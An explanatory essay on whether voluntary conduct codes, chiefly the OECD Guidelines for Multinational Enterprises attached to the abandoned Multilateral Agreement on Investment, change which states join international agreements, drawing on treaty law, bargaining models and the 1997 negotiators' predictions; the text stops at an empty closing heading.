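# Do voluntary conduct codes attached to international agreements affect which states join?

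## What does it mean to attach a voluntary code to an international agreement?

A voluntary code is a written standard of conduct that those it addresses have no legal duty to follow. Governments have drawn up such codes for multinational companies and for themselves. They sometimes attach one to an international agreement by mentioning it in the text, printing it as an annex, or requiring each state to endorse it on joining. Between 1995 and 1998, the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich market economies, negotiated a treaty on foreign investment called the Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI). Nearly all of them wanted to attach the OECD Guidelines, a voluntary code for multinational companies that dates from 1976.

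Some of the MAI negotiators argued that a duty to endorse the Guidelines would deter many states outside the OECD from joining, and others expected the Guidelines to attract them, as the British official Charles Bridge reported in the OECD's *Proceedings of the Special Session on the Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (1997). Either group can be right only if endorsement burdens or benefits the state itself, even though companies remain free to ignore the code. Otherwise, attaching the code should not affect who joins, because a government that dislikes it gives up nothing by accepting it, and a government that likes it can recommend it to companies without joining the agreement.

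### How states join

The 1969 Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, a definition the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* repeats. The states must have intended to create legal rights and duties. A document's title does not reliably show whether it is binding. The 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a binding treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development is a non-binding statement of aspirations.

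The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, is drafting guidance on Rio-style texts. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the drafting committee's provisional definition: a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effect under international law. The committee chose the words "as such" because a non-binding text may still matter legally in other ways, for instance when lawyers use it to interpret a treaty. The Commission has left that issue for later sessions.

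States join a treaty mainly by signing and then ratifying it, or by acceding to it. The Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Criminal Court provides for both in its clause on *Signature/ratification/acceptance/approval/accession*. States could sign it in New York from 10 September 2002 to 30 June 2004. Signing did not yet make them parties, although under general treaty law a signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. To become a party, a state that had signed then had to ratify, a step that gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that had not signed by the deadline could only accede. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, accession has the same legal effect as ratification but is possible only if the treaty provides for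 it or all the parties later agree to it.

Accession matters most here because an acceding state joins an agreement that others have already negotiated. The code is usually in place by then, whereas a state that took part in the negotiations could have tried to weaken or remove a code it didn't want.

Governments adhere to non-binding instruments by formally endorsing them. They do not ratify or accede to them in this sense, but adherence may bring some binding duties.

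### The company and the state

The OECD Guidelines are voluntary for companies but create obligations for the states that join. They are recommendations from governments to multinational companies on labour relations, the environment, disclosure, taxation and other subjects, and are annexed to the OECD's *Declaration on International Investment and Multinational Enterprises* (1976). The 2023 revision describes observance by companies as "voluntary and not legally enforceable", but under it adhering governments make "a binding commitment" to further the effectiveness of the Guidelines. Each government must set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines, answers enquiries and helps to resolve complaints about how companies apply them.

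A mining company that disregards one of these recommendations therefore breaks no law, unless national law requires the same thing. But if the government of the country where it mines has adhered and never opens a contact office, that government has failed in a legal duty, though a small one. Under the decision that governed the contact points in the 1990s, the OECD committee in charge of the Guidelines could clarify their meaning but could not reach conclusions on any single company's conduct.

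Endorsement is also partly political. Bridge told the OECD session of September 1997 that states joining the MAI would probably take on more of a moral and political commitment than a legal one, but could not expect to quietly forget it afterwards. The code's content gives that commitment some weight, since a government that endorses the Guidelines publicly recommends that companies respect their employees' right to trade union representation. Where national law conflicts with a standard in the Guidelines, the present text calls on companies to honour the standard as far as they can without breaking that law. An adhering government may therefore have endorsed a recommendation that conflicts with its own laws.

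Some codes, such as the Rio Declaration, concern the conduct of governments, so the state joining the agreement is also the one the code is meant to guide. The draft MAI cited the Rio Declaration in its preamble, a few lines above the Guidelines. A state joining the treaty would therefore have found one non-binding text about its own policies and another about the behaviour of companies on its territory.

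### Five strengths of attachment

"Attached" covers arrangements that ask very different things of a joining state. Five are worth keeping apart.

| Strength | Form of attachment | What a joining state takes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mention in the preamble | Association with a favourable reference to the code |
| 2 | Annex without duties | A treaty that reproduces the code but requires no action on it |
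| 3 | Annex with a procedural duty | A legal duty connected with the code, such as running a contact office |
| 4 | Condition of accession | Formal endorsement of the code, without which the state cannot join |
| 5 | Reserved benefits | A choice between endorsement and the loss of benefits that endorsing states grant one another |

The MAI negotiators never agreed on how firmly to attach the Guidelines. When the talks ended in April 1998, their draft, *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI)*, still contained competing wordings, with the disputed words in square brackets. In the preamble, the parties were either "noting" the Guidelines or "affirming their support for" them. The Third World Network, a campaigning organisation critical of the treaty, saw the mention as a response to complaints that the MAI was lopsided because it gave investors rights but no responsibilities. If that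 reading is correct, the sentence was aimed more at domestic critics than at states that might join.

The draft also provided for an annex containing the full text of the Guidelines. Under an accompanying clause, annexing them would neither make them binding nor affect how anyone interpreted or applied the treaty, including in disputes. The clause mattered because another bracketed phrase would have made the annexes an integral part of the agreement, and the MAI was to let investors take governments to arbitration. Without the clause, an arbitrator might have used the Guidelines to interpret the treaty's binding provisions. The International Law Commission has yet to address this kind of indirect legal relevance.

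The draft left open whether the annex would impose a procedural duty or no duties at all. It said that Parties "[shall] [are encouraged to]" set up National Contact Points. "Shall" would have required every acceding state to create and staff an office, whereas under "are encouraged to" a state could have accepted the annex and done nothing.

Bridge described an emerging majority in 1997 for requiring states outside the OECD to make a commitment similar to the members' as a condition of accession. The draft treaty contains no such requirement, but it opens accession to any state willing and able to undertake its obligations "on terms agreed between it and the Contracting ...". This would have allowed the existing parties to ask for endorsement case by case. The attachment may therefore be stronger than a treaty's text suggests, so the terms on which individual states joined need checking as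 well.

The OECD Declaration better illustrates reserved benefits. Adhering governments undertake to treat companies from other adhering countries no less favourably than domestic ones, a promise known as national treatment. They undertake only to consider doing the same for companies from elsewhere. The benefit is weak because the promise is itself voluntary. The MAI would have made the same promise binding, also only towards investors from other parties.

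Strength 5 differs from strength 4 in what a state loses by refusing the code. If an agreement makes endorsement a condition of accession but its parties treat outsiders much as they treat each other, a state that refuses can stay out and lose little. It loses more when the parties reserve something valuable for states that endorse the code. An agreement can both require endorsement for accession and reserve benefits for endorsers, as the MAI would have done had the majority view prevailed.

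### What would count as evidence

The cleanest test would be to offer the same states the same agreement twice, once with the code and once without. That is impossible, but optional protocols allow a rough comparison. These are additions to a treaty that states ratify separately, so some parties accept only the main treaty and others accept both. The United Nations guide calls this a "two-tier system" and gives the example of the Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966. The number of parties that ratify the treaty but not the protocol is the most that would have stayed out if the protocol had been compulsory. The real number would be lower, because some would have accepted the protocol in order to join the treaty. Optional protocols are also usually binding, so reluctance to ratify one is weaker evidence of how states would respond to a voluntary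 code.

Another option is to compare one agreement before and after its members add or tighten a code. In 1991, the Guidelines gained a chapter on the environment and the OECD adopted the decision on contact points that was in force during the MAI talks. A drop in new adherents after such a change would be only suggestive evidence that it deterred states, unless the rest of the package and the possible joiners' circumstances had stayed much the same.

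The other main source is the reasons governments themselves give for joining or refusing. Bridge admitted that he and his fellow negotiators had been tempted to argue from what they supposed non-OECD countries thought, then asked the visiting delegations directly whether the Guidelines would affect their decision in either direction. A member's forecast about an absent state is weak evidence, and weaker still when the member already favours or opposes the code. Analysts' arguments need similar caution. Ward (2004), in *The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and non-adhering countries*, asked why countries outside the Guidelines should take an interest in them and found both potential benefits and challenges. Such an argument concerns what governments would have reason to do, which may differ from their actual motives.

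Even first-hand statements need careful interpretation. At the 1997 session, the one question that Brazil's observer, Ricardo Guerra de Araujo, raised about the MAI was how its provisions would fit with existing trade and investment agreements. His prepared remarks did not mention the Guidelines, but an omission from a short diplomatic speech is weak evidence of Brazil's view of them. Two months later, on 14 November 1997, Brazil adhered to the OECD Declaration, including the Guidelines. This sequence suggests that the code was not a serious obstacle for Brazil. It does not establish that the code was an attraction, since Brazil had been seeking closer ties with the OECD since at least 1994 and may have adhered for that reason.

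States can also record an objection while joining. If the treaty allows reservations, a state can use one to exclude or alter the legal effect of a provision for itself, and a government unwilling to run a contact office might try to join this way. A code with no legal effect gives a reservation nothing to exclude, but the government can still attach a declaration of how it understands the text. Reservations and declarations are among the better sources on what a state objected to in an agreement, but a count of parties does not include them.

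The tally has other defects. The MAI has no parties because its negotiators gave up before any state could join, so its zero is not evidence about the Guidelines. The Declaration has 51 adherents on the OECD list, all 38 member countries and 13 others, from Argentina in April 1997 to Bulgaria in June 2022. Each of the 13 adhered to a package that also covers national treatment, conflicting legal requirements and investment incentives, and no version without the Guidelines was on offer for comparison. The figure of 13 also leaves out any country that adhered before joining the OECD, since it now counts among the 38.

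Timing and diplomatic effort also affect how many states join. The UN holds annual events where governments can sign or join treaties, and the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaty Framework* (2011) credits those events with 1,591 treaty actions since 2000. An agreement may gain parties despite an unpopular code because it was heavily promoted, or attract few because it received little attention.

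Counting parties can also miss a real effect. Suppose 60 states would join an agreement without a code. If a required endorsement keeps out eight of them and draws in eight others, the count is still 60, but the eight kept out may be the ones whose companies mattered most. Negotiators also tend to require endorsement where they expect states to give it, and to soften a code when a state they want objects. Agreements with codes may then have as many parties as agreements without them because the drafters had already removed whatever would have kept states away.

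## Why might a code that binds no company keep a state out or draw it in?

A government deciding whether to join an agreement weighs what it would gain or lose from an attached code along with the rest of the package. Researchers have rarely measured these gains and losses for voluntary codes. Most of the relevant theory and evidence concerns binding treaties on currency restrictions, pollution and human rights, and only partly applies to voluntary codes.

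### What a government might lose

The most obvious cost is administrative. A government that must run a contact office needs staff who know the code and other ministries willing to answer their questions. A large, rich state would hardly notice the expense, but a small one might have only a handful of officials working on investment. But few governments would give up a valuable treaty to save a few salaries, so this cost should matter only where the treaty is worth little to the state.

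Complaints could be more troubling for governments, because a case against a company may also reflect badly on the state. When a trade union complains that a foreign-owned factory dismissed its organisers, the case may reveal that the labour inspectorate knew and did nothing, or that national law permits such dismissals. Human rights treaties offer indirect evidence of how governments regard complaint procedures. Nielsen and Simmons (2014) noted in *Rewards for Ratification* that every OECD member had ratified the UN convention against torture, but only half had accepted its Article 22, which lets individuals complain to an international committee. Complaints under Article 22 concern the state's own conduct, so governments would probably be less wary of a procedure aimed at companies.

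A government may also refuse a code that it accepts has no legal force today because it fears what the code could become. The parties might later make the code binding. A large importer might make compliance a condition of tariff preferences, and cite the endorsement as proof that the exporting state had already accepted the standard. The draft MAI's disclaimer about the annexed Guidelines did not protect against trade conditions of this kind. Even an unlikely outcome can deter a state, since a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 is an expected loss of 2, which outweighs the benefit of a treaty worth 1. The fear should be weaker where a state can withdraw as soon as the code becomes binding.

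States may have a material reason to resent rules written by others, since the drafters can ask less of themselves. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, modelled states bargaining over a treaty to cut pollution. In one of his numerical examples, five identical states agree on a treaty under which the state that drafted the proposal emits about 51% less than it would without a treaty, while each of the others emits 75% less. A state acceding to a finished code may likewise find that the code demands least of the countries that wrote it, for example because they already have the offices and labour laws it presupposes.

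Some governments also object on principle, and would reject a text they might have accepted if they had helped write it. Outsiders find it hard to tell this objection from a material one, since a government with a material complaint has good reason to present it as a matter of principle.

### What it might gain

A government that wants foreign investment may hope that endorsing a code will improve its reputation. The closest evidence, which concerns human rights treaties, gives little support for that hope. Nielsen and Simmons checked whether states that ratified four prominent treaties then received more aid, economic agreements and public praise from other states, and found almost no increase. One likely reason is that donors can examine a government's conduct directly. When the United States Congress barred economic aid to severe violators of human rights in 1975, it commissioned a detailed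 report on each potential recipient rather than relying on the treaties that country had ratified. An investor can similarly examine a country's courts and labour relations before building a factory there.

Endorsing a voluntary code should be an even weaker signal than ratifying a treaty, because an insincere government risks less by doing it. The finding does not rule out the reputational motive, however, because Nielsen and Simmons measured what other governments did, and private investors might respond differently. Some governments may also have joined hoping for rewards that never came, although one would expect them to learn from each other's disappointment.

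A host government that finds a foreign mining company too powerful to regulate could gain leverage by holding it to a standard that the company's home government has publicly recommended. But this leverage attracts a state to the agreement only if the state has to join to get it. If the home government promotes the code wherever its companies operate, the host country gains much of the leverage without endorsing anything. Gilligan calls a benefit excludable when the parties can withhold it from outsiders. Lower tariffs are excludable, because a state can set different rates for different countries, but a cleaner atmosphere is not.

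A code may also help a government win support at home. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) argued that ratifying a treaty is usually politically harder for a government than announcing the same policy, because its coalition must include people who want to bind it as well as people who like the policy. A code might bring trade unions and environmental groups into that coalition, or drive employers out of it. Two countries with similar economies could therefore respond differently to the same code, depending on whose votes their governments need.

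Finally, joining may let a state take part in revising the code. This matters most to a government that expects the code to grow stricter or to shape trade and investment whether it joins or not. A government that fears a stricter code therefore has a reason to join if it expects to influence the revisions, and a reason to stay out if it expects the founding members to outvote it.

### Four states and one code

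A voluntary code can change which states join a treaty by changing how much they value membership. Suppose states A, B, C and D value a treaty without a code at 10, 1, −1 and −8, and each joins if its total is positive. Attaching a code that every party must endorse lowers the treaty's value by 2 for A and B, perhaps because they fear complaints about their companies. It raises the value by 3 for C and D, perhaps because the code wins them support at home. The code therefore keeps B out and draws C in, while A still joins and D still stays out.

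| State | Treaty alone | Effect of the code | Treaty with code | Joins without the code | Joins with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −2 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 1 | −2 | −1 | Yes | No |
| C | −1 | +3 | 2 | No | Yes |
| D | −8 | +3 | −5 | No | No |

The treaty has two parties either way, but the code replaces B with C, a change that a count of parties would miss.

Whether a state likes the code also doesn't reliably predict whether it joins. A dislikes the code but joins, and D likes it but stays out, because each has much stronger reasons for its decision. The code changes the decisions of only B and C, which were nearly indifferent about the treaty. If a voluntary code's drawbacks and benefits are usually small, it should affect only states that are nearly indifferent, and there may be few or none.

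The example assumes that the treaty's value to each state does not depend on who else joins. Suppose instead that C wants the treaty mainly for access to B's investors, and that B's absence lowers the treaty's value to C by more than 2. C would then also stay out, leaving A as the only party. A code that deters one important state could therefore also keep out several others that do not object to the code.

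### When keeping states out is the purpose

Negotiators may want an entry condition that unwilling states will refuse, so that membership shows which states are willing. This effect is known as screening. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), von Stein asked whether states comply with treaties because they have promised to, or join only those they were going to comply with anyway. She studied Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept the article agree not to restrict payments for current international transactions such as imports.

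Von Stein's data covered up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Much of the change in policy came before states accepted the article. Starting about four years beforehand, the share of these states that restricted payments fell from 70% to 31%. In that four-year period, once she allowed for economic conditions, future signatories behaved much like states that had already signed. The IMF itself influenced which states signed, since it usually urged members to accept the article only after they had removed most or all of their restrictions. After also trying to adjust statistically for unmeasured differences, such as a government's commitment to open markets, von Stein concluded that the legal obligation had little effect of its own.

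Simmons and Hopkins disputed this. They argued that her estimates were unreliable and that treaties can both screen and constrain. A government may join sincerely and later be tempted to reverse course, and its public commitment then makes that harder. They compared states that accepted Article VIII with similar states that had not, and estimated that acceptance reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by about 24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 43), so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. But the disagreement is about what happens after states join. Simmons and Hopkins accept that treaties screen, and think this is to be expected if treaties are serious commitments.

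Article VIII is binding, and accepting it takes away a policy tool that an unwilling government may want to use. A voluntary code can screen out unwilling states only if endorsing it likewise burdens them more than willing ones. A favourable mention in a preamble places almost no burden on any state, so it should screen out nobody. A duty to hear complaints might have a small screening effect, because a government that suppresses trade unions has more to fear from complaints than one that does not.

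Even then, membership would be an unreliable sign of willingness. State A in the example endorses a code it dislikes because the rest of the treaty is worth 10 to it. The more valuable an agreement is to a state, the less its endorsement shows about its attitude to the code. Absence is also inconclusive. Von Stein suspected that the IMF was better at keeping unready states from signing than at persuading ready ones to sign, since it could not oblige any state to accept the article and some compliant states chose to wait.

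### Does asking more of states mean having fewer of them?

Many scholars have thought that an agreement can have many members or demand a lot of them, but not both. How much it demands is usually called its depth, meaning how far it requires states to change what they would otherwise do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, gave this idea a formal basis, which Gilligan illustrates with eleven states ordered by how much pollution each would like to allow. The members vote on a single limit for all of them, and under majority voting they adopt the one preferred by the member in the middle. If all eleven states join, that is state 6's limit. If only the five greenest join, it is state 3's, which is much stricter. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's own model uses a two-thirds majority, but according to Gilligan this does not change the basic point.

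Some researchers have concluded that large agreements tend to become deeper if they start with few members rather than many. On this view, committed states should begin alone and admit others once they will accept strict rules. A code that deterred reluctant states would then do some good, because those states could not weaken the agreement from within.

Gilligan replied that the conclusion depends on everyone having to accept the same limit. The Kyoto Protocol, for instance, set different limits on greenhouse gas emissions for different countries. In his own model, state *i* would choose to emit *zᵢ* if there were no treaty. When it actually emits *xᵢ*, its welfare is

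*Uᵢ = −(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − Σ xⱼ²*

where the sum runs over all the other states. A state therefore loses when it departs from its own preferred level and when anyone else pollutes. One state proposes a separate limit for each state it invites. If any of them refuses, there is no treaty in that round and bargaining starts again, possibly with a new proposer.

Gilligan then took the five states described earlier and doubled the fifth one's preferred emissions to 2, making it the reluctant member. In a treaty with all five, it emits 1.34, the proposer 0.51 and the other three 0.11 each, for a total of 2.18. If the others exclude it, it still emits 2, the proposer emits 0.47 and the other three emit 0.33 each, for a total of 3.47. Those three cut more when the reluctant state is included because they gain from its reductions, so the proposer can ask more of them in return. In this model, the trade-off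 between depth and membership disappears.

The levels differ between states, but all the states bargain over them, and any invited state can block the treaty by refusing to join. Gilligan's reluctant state would be better off outside while the others cut their emissions (a welfare of −0.55, against −0.74 inside). It joins only because its refusal would delay everyone's cuts. A state considering accession cannot delay them, since the treaty already operates without it, and it may prefer to enjoy the benefits from outside. The model is therefore better evidence that flexible terms need not make an agreement shallow than that they will persuade other states to join later.

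A different arrangement lets each government set its own target, as the 2015 Paris Agreement does. The conference paper *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* credits these self-set targets with broader participation and higher stated ambition, but finds no detectable effect on emissions.

Whether the model of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom or Gilligan's applies to a code depends on how firmly negotiators attach it to the agreement. Under either model, a mention in the preamble or an annex without duties should have little effect, because neither requires states to do more. Such a mention or annex could still deter a government that feared what the code might become.

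The procedural duty to open a contact office applies to every party, but each government decides how many staff the office has and how seriously it takes complaints, so the level of commitment varies. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that depth has several dimensions and that a simple trade-off with membership is probably misleading. Statistical studies of environmental treaties have tested this claim. An attached code fits their argument well because it can add to a state's procedural duties without changing the treaty's main obligations.

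Requiring states to endorse the code before they can accede comes closest to the model of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. Every newcomer must accept the same text or stay out, though the code may burden one state far more than another. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, describe this as a general weakness of multilateral treaties, which offer all states the same agreement however much the burden of compliance differs among them. Separate deals can fit each state better but take more work to arrange. The draft MAI would have allowed a compromise between the two, because the existing parties could agree terms with each acceding state. A government that disliked the Guidelines might have negotiated a milder endorsement, which is closer to the bargaining Gilligan describes.

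In the four-state example, making endorsement optional would give the treaty three parties instead of two only if C benefits from its own endorsement, for instance through support at home. A and B would then join without endorsing the code, and C would join and endorse it. If C instead wanted the code for leverage over companies based in A, A's refusal to endorse would remove that benefit and C would stay out.

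If the treaty reserves benefits for its parties, a state that stays out to avoid the code loses those benefits. Suppose the parties discriminate against outsiders, lowering each outsider's payoff by 2. With the code attached, B joins at −1 because staying out would leave it at −2. Without the code, C joins at −1 for the same reason. A, B and C therefore join with or without the code, so it no longer affects membership. Yet B would have preferred that the treaty did not exist. A long list of parties to such an agreement may include states that endorsed the code only because exclusion would have been worse.

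### The codes that negotiators drop

Negotiators can anticipate all this, and that affects which agreements researchers can observe. In Gilligan's model, the proposer offers every invited state just enough to make it accept, so the first proposal succeeds, but the possibility of refusal still shapes its terms. Real negotiators know less about each other than the model assumes, but they too tend to remove or soften terms they expect an important state to reject.

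Suppose that negotiators consider attaching a code to ten treaties, and that it would deter two states from joining each of five treaties but none from joining the rest. If the negotiators predict this correctly and want more members, they will attach the code only to the five treaties where it deters no one. A researcher who studies the treaties with codes will then find that the code kept no state out, although requiring it in all ten would have reduced membership by ten in total. Studies of existing treaties therefore tend to underestimate how much a compulsory code would deter states from joining.

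The bias can also run the other way. Negotiators may add a code to a treaty that is already in trouble, as the Third World Network believed they had done with the MAI. Such treaties would attract few members anyway, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute their low membership to the code.

Controlling for a state's wealth or trade does not remove either problem, because both arise from what negotiators believed when they chose the terms. Abandoned drafts, bracketed wording and records of meetings, such as those of the OECD's September 1997 session on the MAI, sometimes contain some evidence of those beliefs.

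## What did the negotiators of the 1990s investment agreement expect?

The negotiators of the Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI) left a draft with their disagreements still in brackets, and one of them gave a talk reporting both sides' predictions about the Guidelines. OECD ministers launched the negotiations in May 1995. Near the start, William Witherell, the OECD director responsible for investment, described the plan in *The OECD Multilateral Agreement on Investment*. Members would negotiate the treaty among themselves, consult other countries along the way and then open it for those countries to sign.

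OECD officials tried to make this arrangement more acceptable to outsiders. SUNS (1996), a bulletin on trade and development, reported that they assured a workshop in Hong Kong that the treaty would not be offered on a "take it or leave it" basis. A newcomer could negotiate its conditions of entry, make reservations to certain obligations and possibly get extra time to meet the standards.

### Why the Guidelines came in

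The Guidelines had no settled place in the treaty at first. The negotiating group's progress report, the OECD's *Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (1996), mentioned the 1976 Declaration that contains them only in a list of institutional questions still to address. Trade unions wanted the treaty strongly linked to the Guidelines. A briefing from their advisory committee at the OECD, TUAC's *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, warned that governments had until May 1997 to decide whether to make that link, and urged the committee's affiliates to put pressure on governments.

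Most negotiators came to accept some link between the treaty and commitments from companies. According to the OECD note *Experience with the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* (1998), they widely felt that a treaty that benefited multinational companies called for "counterpart undertakings" from those companies. The exchange was uneven, since investors would gain a right to take governments to arbitration, while companies would face only a recommendation.

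A binding code was not a realistic alternative. In 1976 some governments and the unions hoped the Guidelines would be a first step towards binding rules, but the other governments would not agree. Theodore Vogelaar, then a special consultant to the OECD's Secretary-General, argued that year that a mandatory code would require a lifetime of legislative work, because it would affect tax, company, social and competition law in every country.

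Alan Larson, the American vice-chairman of the negotiating group, gave another reason at the OECD session of September 1997. He said many members worried that a treaty covering only governments' obligations might lead governments to lower environmental and labour standards as they competed for foreign capital.

At the same session, Charles Bridge of the British trade department called the code's influence in the United Kingdom and some other member countries "frankly, modest". He said that labour and environmental groups had made no explicit calls for clear monitoring of the code. But the Guidelines already existed, and all but a small minority of members agreed that the MAI could revive them.

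### What the draft would have required

The provisions on the Guidelines are scattered through the draft in *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*. The table places each one on the five-point scale of attachment.

| Provision | What it would have meant for a party | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | "Noting" the Guidelines, or "affirming" support for them | 1 |
| Annex | The full text printed with the treaty, still non-binding and with no effect on the treaty's interpretation | 2 |
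| OECD work on the Guidelines | Encouragement to take part, at the OECD's invitation | 2 |
| Contact points, "are encouraged to" | A suggestion that the party open an office | 2 |
| Contact points, "shall" | A legal duty to open an office | 3 |
| Revisions | A chance to refuse a revised text of the Guidelines | No change |
| Accession | Terms agreed with the existing parties | 4, if they insisted on endorsement |

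The choice between "shall" and "are encouraged to" mattered most legally. The clause that denied the annex any effect on the treaty would not have cancelled a duty to open a contact office, because that duty stood in a separate paragraph. Marino Baldi, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the experts on dispute settlement, told the 1997 session that arbitration should in principle cover all obligations under the MAI. On that view, one party could have taken another to arbitration for having no contact office, though it is hard to imagine a government doing so. No government could have brought a case over a company's failure to follow the Guidelines.

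Revisions were a more practical concern, because members planned to review the Guidelines once they had finished the MAI. A state would have joined knowing that the code might soon change. The draft set out two statements that a party could make when it signed. The first would apply a revised text to that party unless it objected within 180 days of being notified, and the second would apply it only if the party declared its acceptance. Both allowed a state to keep the old text, but under the first, a state whose small ministry missed the deadline would have ended up with the new one.

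The draft provided for these statements "upon signature", and states could sign only until the treaty entered into force. A state that acceded later would probably have had to ask for the same option in its accession terms. Several delegations also wanted the MAI's parties to be able to adopt any revised Guidelines "developed in the OECD". Non-members that joined the MAI would then have depended on revisions made in the OECD, although one proposal would have let them take part in follow-up work on an equal footing with members.

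A government that feared the Guidelines would one day become binding had some protection, because no amendment to the treaty could take effect until every party had ratified it. But leaving would have been slow. A party could not give notice of withdrawal for the first five years, and the treaty would have continued to protect existing investments for fifteen years after the notice. The Guidelines could also acquire legal force outside the treaty. The 1998 OECD note mentions one case in which a national court had decided to apply them.

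Xavier Musca, a French treasury official, told the 1997 session that some of the benefits the MAI would have reserved for its parties (strength 5) would also have gone to countries outside it. The General Agreement on Trade in Services, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, requires its members to give one another the best treatment they give any country. Where the two treaties overlapped, MAI parties would have had to extend their additional market opening to every WTO member "free of charge". A WTO member that disliked the Guidelines could thus have stayed out of the MAI and still received part of what the parties had agreed. The negotiators were looking for a remedy, which Musca did not describe.

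### When contact offices became compulsory

Bridge told his audience that OECD governments had been under a binding obligation to set up National Contact Points since 1991, but the OECD's 1998 note dates the obligation to 1984. According to the note, the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, "called on" members to establish contact points in 1979, then made this a legal obligation in 1984 by deciding that they "shall" do so.

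The evidence better supports 1984 than 1991 as the year the duty began. The Council decision that Bridge attached to his talk, headed "1991 Council Decision", also uses "shall", which confirms that the duty existed in 1991 but not that it began then. That decision replaces an earlier one numbered C(79)143, evidently from 1979. A wholly new decision in 1991 would probably have replaced the 1984 one instead, so Bridge's text may be the 1984 decision with later amendments. The note also tracks how the wording changed from one review to the next, whereas Bridge was summarising the position for newcomers.

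The earlier date gives some support to governments' fear that a voluntary code will become binding. The Guidelines stayed voluntary, but within five years the procedure attached to them changed from a request to a duty. The MAI negotiators were choosing between almost the same two wordings.

Yet the duty was light. Under the 1984 review, a government could give the work to an existing department, a group of ministries, or a body that included employers' and employees' representatives. In some member countries people rarely or never approached the contact point, and in others the companies and unions concerned hardly knew it existed. When the OECD's investment committee sent members a questionnaire about their contact points in the 1990s, only sixteen replied. A government outside the OECD could reasonably have concluded that the word "shall" would require little of it.

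### The two predictions

Bridge spoke on 17 September 1997, when the negotiations were supposedly near their end. Ministers had extended the talks by a year in May, and sessions were to take place every six weeks from the week Bridge spoke, as Neal (1997), a member of the United States Congress, told the House of Representatives. The participant list for the OECD session includes officials from 34 economies outside the organisation, among them China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Egypt and South Africa.

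The sceptics expected that a duty to endorse the code would deter many such countries. They pointed to the WTO, where proposals to link trade with labour and environmental standards had caused bitter disputes. Members who thought more highly of the Guidelines replied that the WTO debate was quite different, and that many non-members would see political and economic advantages in having the Guidelines operate in their countries.

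Bridge did not say what made the debates different. One plausible difference is that a labour clause in the WTO might have reduced a country's exports, whereas the Guidelines were recommendations to foreign companies on good conduct, with no trade penalty for ignoring them. The sceptics' analogy is therefore weak if it concerns the code's short-run effects but stronger if it concerns governments' suspicion, since a government that had just kept labour standards out of one forum might not welcome them in another, however mildly worded.

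The supporters had some historical evidence for their view. In 1972 developing countries had asked the United Nations for codes of conduct to control multinational companies, and the negotiations that followed never produced an agreed text. Governments that had sought such a code were unlikely to object to the idea of one. But they had wanted to negotiate it in the UN, where they had a vote. By the 1990s, attitudes to foreign investment had also become much more positive in a growing number of developing countries, according to a history of the MAI distributed by The New Zealand Initiative, a think tank. A government eager for investors might have valued a code for companies less than it would have in 1972.

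Bridge also said that, in return, a joining state would probably have a moral and political right to expect companies from other MAI parties to respect the Guidelines on its territory. The code's wording helped the supporters, because it gave states a reason to join rather than enjoy this leverage from outside. In the version that OECD (1997) printed among its basic texts on investment, companies should take into account the policy objectives "of the Member countries in which they operate". The introduction says that international co-operation should extend to all states, but the recommendation does not mention the objectives of other host countries. Joining would have brought a country formally within the recommendation.

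The sceptics could have cited Turkey, which was already an OECD member when it abstained from adopting the Declaration and the Guidelines in 1976. It adhered only in March 1981. This shows that a government could hesitate over a package containing a voluntary code, but the code may not have been the reason, because the package also covered national treatment.

William Dymond of Canada emphasized a different factor, telling the same session that the reservations countries could make to the treaty would "in large measure" determine their readiness to adhere. He was not discussing the Guidelines, but if he was right, they would have made little difference to who joined. Larson said that the agreement was worth having even if only the 29 OECD countries and the European Union took part, and that the members were not trying to recruit others. A negotiator with that attitude could accept losing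 a few possible parties in exchange for a code that might win the treaty support at home.

### What non-members answered

Bridge doubted that there was a single "non-OECD view". The OECD's volume contains no direct answer to his question to the visiting officials. It is a selection of papers with no record of the discussion, and the only paper from a non-member, Brazil's, does not mention the Guidelines.

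Bridge believed that a number of participants at a symposium in Seoul earlier that year, on 3 and 4 April 1997, had shared the supporters' view. The OECD's *Multilateral agreement on investment* (1997) is a 57-page selection of the symposium's papers. Bridge named neither speakers nor countries, and it is unclear whether these participants spoke for their governments. His recollection is some evidence that the code appealed to people outside the OECD, but it is second-hand, and people who attend a symposium on a treaty may be more interested in joining it than most.

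While the MAI talks were under way, several non-members expressed interest in joining the OECD Declaration, which includes the Guidelines. By April 1998, five non-members (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Hong Kong and Slovakia) were taking part in the negotiating group as full observers. By that November, Argentina, Brazil and Chile had adhered to the Declaration. An MAI duty to endorse the Guidelines would have added almost nothing to these three countries' commitments, so the sceptics' prediction that it would deter states from joining looks wrong for some of the countries most likely to join.

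The prediction that "many" would stay out may still have been right about other countries. Those that sought observer status were already interested in the treaty, so a small added burden was unlikely to put them off. The other 29 non-member economies at the September session included some, such as India and Egypt, that might have been much less willing to join. The prediction was mainly about countries like these, and neither side produced a statement from any of them.

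### Why the talks ended

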